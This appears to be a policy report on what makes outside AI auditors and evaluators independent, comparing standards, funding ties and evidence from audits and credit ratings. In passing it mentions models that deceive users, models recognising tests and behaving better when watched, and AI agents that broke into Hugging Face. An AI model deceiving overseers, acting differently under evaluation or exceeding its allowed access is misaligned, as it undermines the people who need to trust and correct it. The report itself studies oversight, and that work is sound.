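# Regulating claims of independence made by third-party AI auditors and evaluators

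## Who checks AI systems from outside, and why does the word "independent" matter?

The companies that build AI systems, called developers, test their own products. Many also bring in outside organisations, some to test what a model can do and how it behaves, and others to check whether the company follows the safety practices it describes. These organisations usually call themselves independent, and developers repeat the word to customers, regulators and the public. In this report, an independence claim is any public statement by either side that the outside organisation is independent. Lawmakers have recently begun to write the word "independent" into bills and statutes.

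It matters whether a claim of independence is true because readers give more credit to a favourable test result from an outsider with nothing to gain than to one from a company's own staff. Whether the outsider has something to gain depends on its ties to the developer, such as payment, shareholding, past employment or the developer's control over what it may publish. Fathom, a US nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed checking of AI, holds that independence separates "a credible evaluation from a paid endorsement". The field has no shared definition of independence, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* also reports.

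### Evaluations and audits

Evaluators typically test an AI model by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure capability, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. The developer may respond by adding safeguards, by fixing the fault and testing again, or by postponing the release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much about a model's behaviour outside the specific settings tested.

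An auditor reports whether a company meets a standard, a law or a claim. Financial auditors, for example, compare a company's accounts with published accounting principles. An AI audit of this kind also needs criteria, but the field has few. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, proposed some in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). They include whether a system suits its intended use, whether its controls and performance match the company's claims, whether the data behind it are of adequate quality, and whether someone with real authority who had no part in building it reviews it internally. One organisation that advised the agency wanted audit questions kept as close as possible to yes or no, because an auditor might be liable for false assurance. Where no agreed standard exists, NTIA expected auditors to weigh many factors instead, and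 it considered disclosure of scope and method critical.

In practice, people use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a cybersecurity and compliance firm, told Fathom that terms like "AI audit" are so "semantically charged" that a listener can hardly know whether they refer to, for example, a review of a company's governance or a test for biased outcomes. Some evaluations also examine a company's safety protocols, which effectively makes them audits. So the phrase "independent audit" on a company's website could describe a few days of questioning a chatbot or a months-long inspection of internal controls.

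The loose use of the word "audit" matters for independence because financial auditing and AI testing come from different professions. Financial auditors work under detailed rules about which ties disqualify them. For example, they may not hold a financial stake in a company whose books they examine, and they face professional consequences if they do. AI testing grew largely out of research and has no equivalent rules. An evaluator that calls its work an "audit" can therefore gain some of the credibility of financial auditing without accepting its restrictions.

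### First, second and third parties

Specialists in product certification classify checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the maker examines its own product, as when an AI developer's safety team tests the developer's model. In a second-party check, someone with an interest in using the product examines it, typically a customer, such as a bank that tries out a chatbot before buying it. In a third-party check, a body with no stake on either side examines the product. An outside evaluator of an AI system does third-party work, provided that it has no such stake.

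Writers on AI policy tend to omit that proviso and use "third-party" for any organisation other than the developer, including a contractor that the developer chose and pays. Sullivan instead calls audit firms and certification bodies the second party. His third party is the accreditors above them, who make sure that everyone follows the same rules. He says people will suspect an examiner of partiality as long as the company under examination pays for the examination. On Sullivan's usage, much of what the AI industry calls third-party assessment is second-party assessment. Calling an assessor "third-party" therefore does not settle whether it is independent.

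First-party checks have advantages. The developer's staff can see material that outsiders cannot, and NTIA judged in 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones. Some industry groups told the agency that companies examine themselves less thoroughly when they must publish the results. But companies may judge themselves leniently, and NTIA concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough.

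### The kinds of assessor

The best-known evaluators of frontier models (the most capable ones) are small research groups, most of them nonprofits. The most prominent is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). Others include Transluce, also a nonprofit, and Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models deceive their users. Commercial firms sell testing or build it into products. Vals AI, a for-profit startup, makes benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that measure how well models handle the work of particular industries. Governments also run institutes, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce. These institutes do not rely on client fees, but their budgets and leadership depend on the government of the day. Large accounting and consulting firms do this work too, including Accenture, which works on AI safety through its specialist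 business Faculty. Academics and civil-society groups outside these organisations also evaluate models.

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, estimated to NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. It is growing fast. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024 (CNBC, 2026). It still employs fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. The leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people.

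The difference in size gives developers more power to set terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. It got four, and it narrowed its assessment. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of an evaluation. The standard states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the rush happens because the companies have all the bargaining power.

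Nobody has settled who should pay auditors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor whose report displeases the company might worry, "Is my business going to dry up?" Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays Accenture directly for its work inside the company, but has said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. METR declines payment from AI companies and relies on other funders. Independent funding would not remove every tie, because few people have the necessary skills. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that those who do will probably have crossed paths with the developers during their careers.

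### Claims that a reader cannot check

Evaluators make independence claims to funders, possible clients and the public. METR, for instance, states that it has autonomy over its research methods. Developers make them in the "system cards" that accompany new models, in announcements and in sales material. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI described close collaboration with "independent safety organizations" as a core part of its safety work. Business customers told Fathom in interviews that they needed independent assurance they could point to. Governments use the word "independent" when they decide whose assessments will count. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, has "Independent Evaluation" in its full title. It provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private assessors that the government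 would license. California has enacted its own laws on AI assessors.

Readers have little to test a claim of independence against, because many of the ties that would disprove it are visible only to the two parties. When Anthropic announced its work with Accenture, NPR noticed that the two already had a separate business relationship, in which Accenture promoted Anthropic's AI tools to corporate customers. Neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Other ties come to light only because an evaluator volunteers them. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and to free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. An evaluator that discloses less can look more independent than METR to outsiders, who have no way to check.

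Readers cannot judge an evaluator's claim of independence by the quality of its work, because that quality is hard to assess. The same prompt can produce different answers from the same model, and an update can make last month's test out of date. Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. If an evaluator reports no serious problem and none occurs, the evaluation may have been excellent, or it may have been worthless and the developer lucky. If something does go wrong, the evaluator can fairly reply that its tests covered only certain settings. Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot tell how good it was even after receiving it. Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples.

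Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that he feels sorry for clients, who "can't really tell who's legitimate" and so go by reputation, personal contacts and labels. Any evaluator can easily call itself independent, so the label doesn't distinguish one that turned down a developer's money to stay independent from one that accepted it. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that "being a purely independent evaluator is nearly impossible" because the surrounding institutions do not exist yet.

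### How the word entered national policy in autumn 2026

Until the summer of 2026, this mainly concerned specialists. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to write a report on the incident. In early September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

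On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could catch up with what the models could do. He proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to verify its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards. The third step would be an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and promised that the evaluators could publish without its editorial control.

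Amodei's reason was that first-party reporting is weak. Anthropic's risk documents already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote in the essay, as quoted in Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to bring in "independent evaluators with employee-like access". Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture in mid-September, and OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, as CNBC reported.

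The White House took up the idea less than three weeks after the essay. On September 29 President Trump met nearly two dozen technology executives and signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The signatories agreed on four layers of control for every company that trains and deploys frontier models. The first is internal controls on what the models can do and how they behave, and the second is an internal team that makes sure those controls work. Third, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which will carry out "independent assessments" of the same controls. Fourth, an "independent committee of the board of directors" will receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems. This wording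 comes from the text in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*; some other reports shorten the third promise to "independent external auditor", which leaves out the evaluators.

The word "independent" thus occurs three times in two clauses, neither of which defines it. American stock exchanges specify in their listing rules which directors count as independent, so the word has a ready meaning for the board committee. The signatories pointed to nothing similar for the outside assessor. They did not say who would choose the auditors, what standards the auditors would apply or what penalty would follow a breach, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) observed. A developer could comply with the wording of the promise by hiring a firm of its choice, on its own terms, and calling it independent.

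The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It still matters because the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also reported that Trump planned to name someone to oversee the accord. If Congress copied the third promise into a statute, it would have to decide what "independent" requires.

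Independence can refer to ideology as well as money. Eastland (2026) explained in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that, before the accord, Trump administration officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do this work because of their ideology. Many safety reviewers have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. An official worried about those links may see a consulting firm with a large developer contract as more neutral than a nonprofit that takes no money from developers. Someone who shares Venkatasubramanian's worry about lost business would rank the two the other way.

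The First Amendment, which protects free speech, would complicate an American law regulating claims of independence. Governments may punish misleading advertising, and an unfounded claim of independence can mislead. But the amendment limits their power to restrict truthful statements, including an evaluator's truthful statement that it is independent.

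## What counts as real independence, and which ties change the result?

To punish false claims of independence, a regulator must first know what makes such a claim true, and people who assess AI use the word more or less broadly. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent when the evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing power and access. They also require that the evaluators can run and repeat the tests, and that their organisation lasts long enough to keep doing so. Developers use the word in a narrower sense. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the forum's member developers, outside assessments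 may "add robust methodological independence". That covers only how someone runs the tests, so a contractor that the developer picked, paid and bound to secrecy could provide it.

Ties are easier to check one at a time. An assessor may be tied to a developer through payment, shares, past jobs or the developer's control over publication. It may also depend on the developer's decisions about who gets the work, what the assessor tests and what it sees. Its staff may hope for a job with the developer or hold strong beliefs about AI. An assessor can be free of several of these ties and still have others.

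### The private standards

AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which SecureBio reported its shortened access to Astra, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, works for Transluce, as NPR noted. Evaluators largely wrote the standard for themselves. SecureBio helped to develop it, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) lists it among the standards METR's staff contributed to. The standard includes a checklist that the evaluator completes for a particular evaluation, so it covers the conditions of that evaluation and does not certify the organisation that did it.

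In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposed a longer and more demanding scheme, in which outside auditors would verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information. The paper's 48 contributors, who did not have to endorse all of it, include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. No auditor has to follow the proposal. The paper also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies.

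The third standard, ISO/IEC 17020, is an international standard for inspection bodies, not AI auditors. Inspection bodies examine things such as lifts, boilers or cargo and judge whether they meet requirements. The 2012 edition sorts these bodies into three types. A Type A body has no part in designing, making, supplying, installing, buying, owning, using or maintaining the items it inspects, and it does not belong to a company that does. A Type B body is a separate unit of a larger organisation and inspects only for that organisation, such as an oil company's pipeline inspection department. A Type C body may design or supply the kind of item it inspects and still inspect for outside customers, provided it keeps that work, and the people responsible for it, separate from inspection.

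ISO/IEC 17020 requires all three types of inspection body to be impartial and classifies them by their independence. In AI, a developer's internal safety team would resemble a Type B body, and a firm that sells safety software and also tests models would resemble Type C. Only an organisation that neither belongs to a developer nor sells such software could claim Type A.

### Payment and ownership

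AEF-1 allows a developer to pay its evaluator, provided that the payment does not depend on the findings and the developer does not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. SecureBio, which applies these rules, asks some for-profit firms to cover its costs, takes no money from others, and discloses in every public report whether it received funding. The rules do not address the concern Suresh Venkatasubramanian raised about losing clients, because even if the fee is fixed, the next year's contract might depend on the findings.

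Income from a developer threatens an assessor's independence more when it makes up a larger share of the assessor's total income. An assessor can afford to lose a developer that provides a twentieth of its income, but not one that provides most of it. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* commits it to publishing each year the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees. The policy also rules out any funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a subject off limits.

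Other proposals would change who pays. Brundage and colleagues want every financial relationship disclosed and call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, suggests that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first instalment. Since that forum belongs to the developers, the fund would separate an evaluator from any single developer but not from developers as a group, unless someone else controlled the spending.

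Refusing a developer's money does not by itself make an evaluator independent. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the developer controls the terms whether it commissions and pays for an evaluation or merely agrees to one. Payment adds a conflict of interest, but an unpaid evaluator may still face limits on what it can report.

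Shares raise a similar problem, and the standards differ more on them. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose equity stakes. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that its ban on control covers only the developer whose system is under test. The ban would not stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, though the evaluator would have to disclose any OpenAI shareholding. In medicine, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant. An expert with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

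The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for greater independence for evaluators who work inside companies. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has over 100 signatories, states that frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators' organisations or have other significant commercial business with them. Because the letter refers to frontier companies in general, it would also exclude control by a rival of the developer. The ban on other significant business would be hard to meet for a consulting firm that does other work for the developer.

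Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company and have others on the team disclose theirs. As in financial auditing, the reasoning is that a lead auditor decides what the report concludes, and disclosure does not stop that person from gaining if the share price rises. By this reasoning, the family rules in AEF-1 seem too loose. They cover direct shareholdings of a spouse or dependant, but Bak-Coleman notes that an evaluator could give his shares to his sister without triggering any question on the checklist. The checklist also does not reveal whether the evaluator's donors hold shares in AI companies.

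### Who controls the work

Developers usually choose their own assessors, and AEF-1 and ISO/IEC 17020 both allow this. A developer could approach several auditors, learn roughly how strict each would be and hire the most lenient, and the public would see only that auditor's report. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement so that a company could not use the contract to reward leniency. But a company could still choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency.

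AEF-1 gives the evaluator autonomy over scope, methods and the presentation of results. Brundage and colleagues are more specific. They want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of confirming an approach the company selected, and to be able to widen the scope when problems emerge.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims, at least for the risk that a model covertly works against its developer. This gives everyone something definite to check, but it also leaves part of the agenda with the developer, because evaluators have little to test if the company makes few claims.

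Evaluators are less independent if they control their methods but not the resources needed to use them. Adan and colleagues coded documents on twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, and on the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises. They recorded who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it. In the African projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources never achieved more than partial independence. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili, and were credited as co-authors of the published report. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no evidence that the Kenyan institute ran a model itself. The sample is small and the coding involved judgement,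 but the study shows how a named co-author of an evaluation may be unable to repeat it.

An assessor with little access must take the developer's word for what it cannot see, even if it has no financial ties to the developer. Under AEF-1, evaluators need enough time and computing power, and at least the ability to put open-ended queries to the model. Ideally, they can also see its internal workings. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely more heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. In its letter, the forum asks for access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

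Wider access can also give a developer more influence over an evaluator, because the evaluator has more to lose if the developer withdraws that access. Bak-Coleman lists this among the problems AEF-1 cannot address. In its letter, the forum responds to this problem by asking for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report and limits on lawsuits. The letter does not oblige a company to invite the same evaluator back.

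The last decision is what the public gets to read. SecureBio sends its reports to developers before publication to identify confidential business information. Developers may not remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding, and SecureBio says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. The forum's letter would put a time limit on redactions and confine them to intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public reports if the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full version.

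ISO/IEC 17020, by contrast, requires an inspection body to keep what it learns about a client confidential and to tell the client beforehand what it intends to make public. That suits a factory owner who wants to know whether a boiler is safe, but it does little to help a reader find out whether a developer suppressed a result.

### Former jobs, future jobs and shared beliefs

AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether any evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that someone who left the developer last month, finished a consulting contract last week or has a job offer in hand could truthfully answer no. The standard also has a general duty to disclose potential conflicts clearly, which could cover all of these cases, but the checklist has no question about them. Scientific journals commonly consider past interests too.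 The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for instance, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within 48 months before a paper's submission.

Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and auditing. These periods would limit who can work on audits in a field with few experienced people. A former employee may know where a developer's safety process is weakest, and a strict rule would keep that person out of the audits where the knowledge is most useful, at least for a while.

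People disagree about whether shared beliefs belong on the list. Someone who already believes that AI may destroy humanity could design tests that look for that danger and read ambiguous results as signs of it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's members have close ties to both the AI industry and charities connected with effective altruism, through funders, board members and staff who move between them. Trump administration officials also distrusted some of these groups, but for political reasons.

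Others would keep beliefs out of the definition. Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) that everyone brings beliefs and experience to research, and that grouping these with financial conflicts makes the rules on both less clear. A view about AI is also much harder to give up than shares. Fees and job offers give an evaluator reasons to be lenient with the developer, whereas alarm about AI gives reasons to be harsh, so a reader worried about whitewashing would care much more about the fees and job offers. But financial interests and beliefs can mix, as when a donor who funds safety work out of conviction also owns shares in a developer.

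To limit the effect of ideology without screening anyone's opinions, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that independent verification organizations apply criteria set by lawmakers rather than decide for themselves which risks deserve regulation. This would reduce the influence of ideology on the choice of topics, but it could still affect how evaluators interpret the results.

### One invented evaluator under three standards

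Suppose a nonprofit evaluates a large developer's models. Foundations fund it, and it takes no money from the developer. Four of its staff work inside the developer's offices, with passes and accounts much like those of employees. The developer can redact the nonprofit's reports before publication. The founder left a job at the developer eighteen months ago.

| Fact | AEF-1 | Brundage and colleagues | ISO/IEC 17020 |
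|---|---|---|---|
| No money from the developer | Pass | Pass | No effect on type, since clients may pay |
| Staff inside the developer | Pass, if the developer does not employ them | Pass, since deep access is a requirement | Type A if they only test; not Type A if they help to build the model |
| Redactions by the developer | Pass if confined to confidential material; fail if they can hide bad results | Pass if the board gets the full report | No failure, since reports may stay confidential |
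| Founder's former job | Pass on the checklist, which has no question about it | Fail if the cooling-off period is longer than eighteen months | A risk that the body must identify and reduce |

The nonprofit could truthfully announce that it takes no developer money and satisfies the AEF-1 checklist. A critic could also be right that its founder should not be leading this work yet, because the critic would be applying a different test to the same organisation.

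Small changes to the facts can change the answers. If the founder kept shares in the developer, AEF-1 would call for disclosure, while Brundage and colleagues would not let the founder lead the audit. If the founder were negotiating to return to the developer, the answer to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment would still be no. If the contract let the developer delete any passage it disliked, the nonprofit would lose the analytic autonomy that AEF-1 requires, even with the same funding and staff.

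A consulting firm that the developer chose and pays could still qualify as Type A if it has no part in building models. The nonprofit would lose that status if its four embedded staff started helping the developer write safeguards, even if it earned nothing from the help. It would then be more independent than the firm in payment but less independent in role, and no single ranking covers both. "Independent" therefore describes a set of facts about an assessor and a particular job. Readers can check a statement such as "the developer paid for this test and could not edit the report", but they can't check the word "independent" on its own.

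### What happened when Gujarat changed who chose and paid its auditors

Standards list ties that might influence an assessment, but finding out which ones do requires a comparison. The best one available comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, much as AI developers do. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports the results of a two-year field experiment with this system.

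Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules. The regulator's scheme assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to these repeat measurements. The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

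Under the old rules, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the researchers' own measurements showed that about 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully at the plants where the new ones applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants under the new rules then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters cut most.

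This is strong evidence that the terms on which auditors work can corrupt their results and that changing those terms can correct the problem. It does not establish which change was responsible, because random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses were introduced more or less together. A pooled fund for AI evaluators, without any check on their accuracy, would reproduce only part of that combination.

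Observational evidence from factories points in the same direction. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, and also when the same individuals had audited the factory before. Suppliers who pay for their own audits may differ in other ways from those who do not, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison. The finding on repeat visits concerns the familiarity that grows between assessors and the people they visit, which none of the AI standards above treats in much depth.

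### Credit ratings and the issuer's money

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors rely on the ratings, but since the 1970s the borrower has generally paid for them. An AI evaluator is in the same position when a developer pays it to inform the public.

The two largest agencies began charging issuers instead of investors at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares their ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the agency had a stronger incentive to rate generously. Another change at Standard & Poor's in 1974 could have caused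 the rise, but it would also have to explain why only those bonds were affected.

Client size seems to matter as well. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) examined mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds backed by pools of home loans. Investors demanded higher yields on securities from large issuers than on those from small issuers with the same rating, especially in the boom years of 2004 to 2006. The large issuers' securities later lost more of their value. Investors apparently suspected that large issuers got more lenient ratings, and the losses suggest they were right. AI evaluators who charge fees face an extreme version of this problem because only a handful of frontier developers exist to hire them.

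Ratings research also provides the clearest evidence on future jobs. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied rating analysts who left to work for companies they had rated, and compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies (*Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, 2016). The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings in the period before they moved, but not the ratings of the other companies they covered, so general generosity is an unlikely explanation.

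Yet the prospect of a job can also make people work harder. Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) found that analysts who later moved to investment banks had rated complex securities more accurately than colleagues who rated similar ones at the same time. Banks look for evidence of skill when they want to hire skilled analysts. The two findings are consistent if the main danger is in rating the particular firm that will hire you. If so, asking whether an evaluator is discussing a job with the developer it is evaluating matters more than banning moves into the industry. AEF-1's checklist doesn't include that question.

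Competition from assessors paid by different parties may help. Han Xia's 2014 *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* found that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company responded more closely to its credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began to rate that company. The forum's request that each developer embed several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree follows a similar logic. This arrangement would work less well if the evaluators had the same funders.

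### Disclosure can make advice worse

Many of the rules above require an assessor to reveal a tie and leave readers to adjust for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, tested whether people do this. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, using suggestions from advisers who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The experimenters told only some of the guessers about the incentive for high guesses.

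Advisers with an incentive for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with an incentive for high guesses suggested about $20 when the incentive was undisclosed and about $24 when it was disclosed. Guessers discounted advice they knew was biased, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their guesses averaged roughly $14 when advisers had an incentive for accuracy, $17 when the bias was undisclosed and $18 when it was disclosed, so disclosure left them worse off. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or may feel free to mislead people who have been warned.

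Later experiments narrowed this result. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, by Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009), reported that disclosure could reduce bias when the people receiving the advice were able to punish the adviser. *Nothing to Declare*, by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, one of the original researchers (2014), reported on advisers who could choose whether to take on a conflict. More of them avoided it when they would have to disclose it, or could choose to, so that they could report having none.

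That last situation resembles AI evaluation more closely than the coin jar does. An evaluator decides whether to accept a developer's money, knows that critics will read its disclosures, and hopes to keep its reputation for years. Disclosure might therefore lead it to refuse some ties that would be embarrassing to reveal. Disclosure will probably do less about ties that nobody in the field can avoid, such as dependence on developers for access. An evaluator can only disclose those ties, and a general reader won't know how much to discount a favourable report from an evaluator that hopes for access next year.

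### The evidence on AI evaluators

Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with AI evaluators. Adan and colleagues describe who controlled what in a small number of projects, but they don't measure whether the findings were accurate. Bak-Coleman's examples show that ties exist and that a checklist can miss them. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR reported that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give on how fast the company's research was accelerating. This is direct evidence that the redactions affected what readers learned, but it doesn't show whether METR's conclusion would have differed under other terms.

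Evidence from other fields applies unevenly to AI assessors. It is strongest on payment, selection and future employment, where they face the same incentives. Studies of pollution audits and bond ratings offer almost nothing on privileged access, and the studies above do not test whether shared ideology distorts an assessment. The researchers in Gujarat could also learn the true reading by putting an instrument in the same chimney. AI testers lack that advantage because a model's answers vary, so a second team could disagree with the first even if both did honest work.

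A partial version of the Gujarat design would still be possible. Developers could agree to let a third body assign evaluators to model releases at random, and to let a second team, unaware of the first team's results, repeat a sample of the tests on a saved copy of the model. Enough repetitions would distinguish ordinary variation from a consistent bias towards the developer. With so few evaluators and frontier developers, detecting anything but a large effect would take many releases. Pooling results across companies would help, but the companies would have to let an outsider choose their evaluators, and the power to choose them is one of the things the experiment would test.

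## How well do today's claims of independence hold up?

Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI evaluators, so readers can only check a claim of independence against the ties that the parties disclose or outsiders find. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let evaluators work inside the company and called them independent. Both companies and several of the evaluators published some of the terms.

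### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), includes Anthropic's own test of independence, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the redacted material.

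Anthropic had wanted more control than this. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant power over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks then said that Anthropic had become more open. The fear has some basis, since information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how risky its models are. But Anthropic still decides whether a redaction is narrow enough. If METR objects, readers will know that the two disagree, but not who is right.

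METR passes the financial part of Anthropic's test. It states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Operational dependence is harder to rule out, because METR relies on free use of the companies' models and needs Anthropic's permission to be in its building.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison fails on this point, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Expelling METR after a bad report would probably damage Anthropic's reputation, but no law would prevent it.

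### Anthropic's other evaluators

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier will carry out narrow investigations and will need Anthropic's approval to publish.

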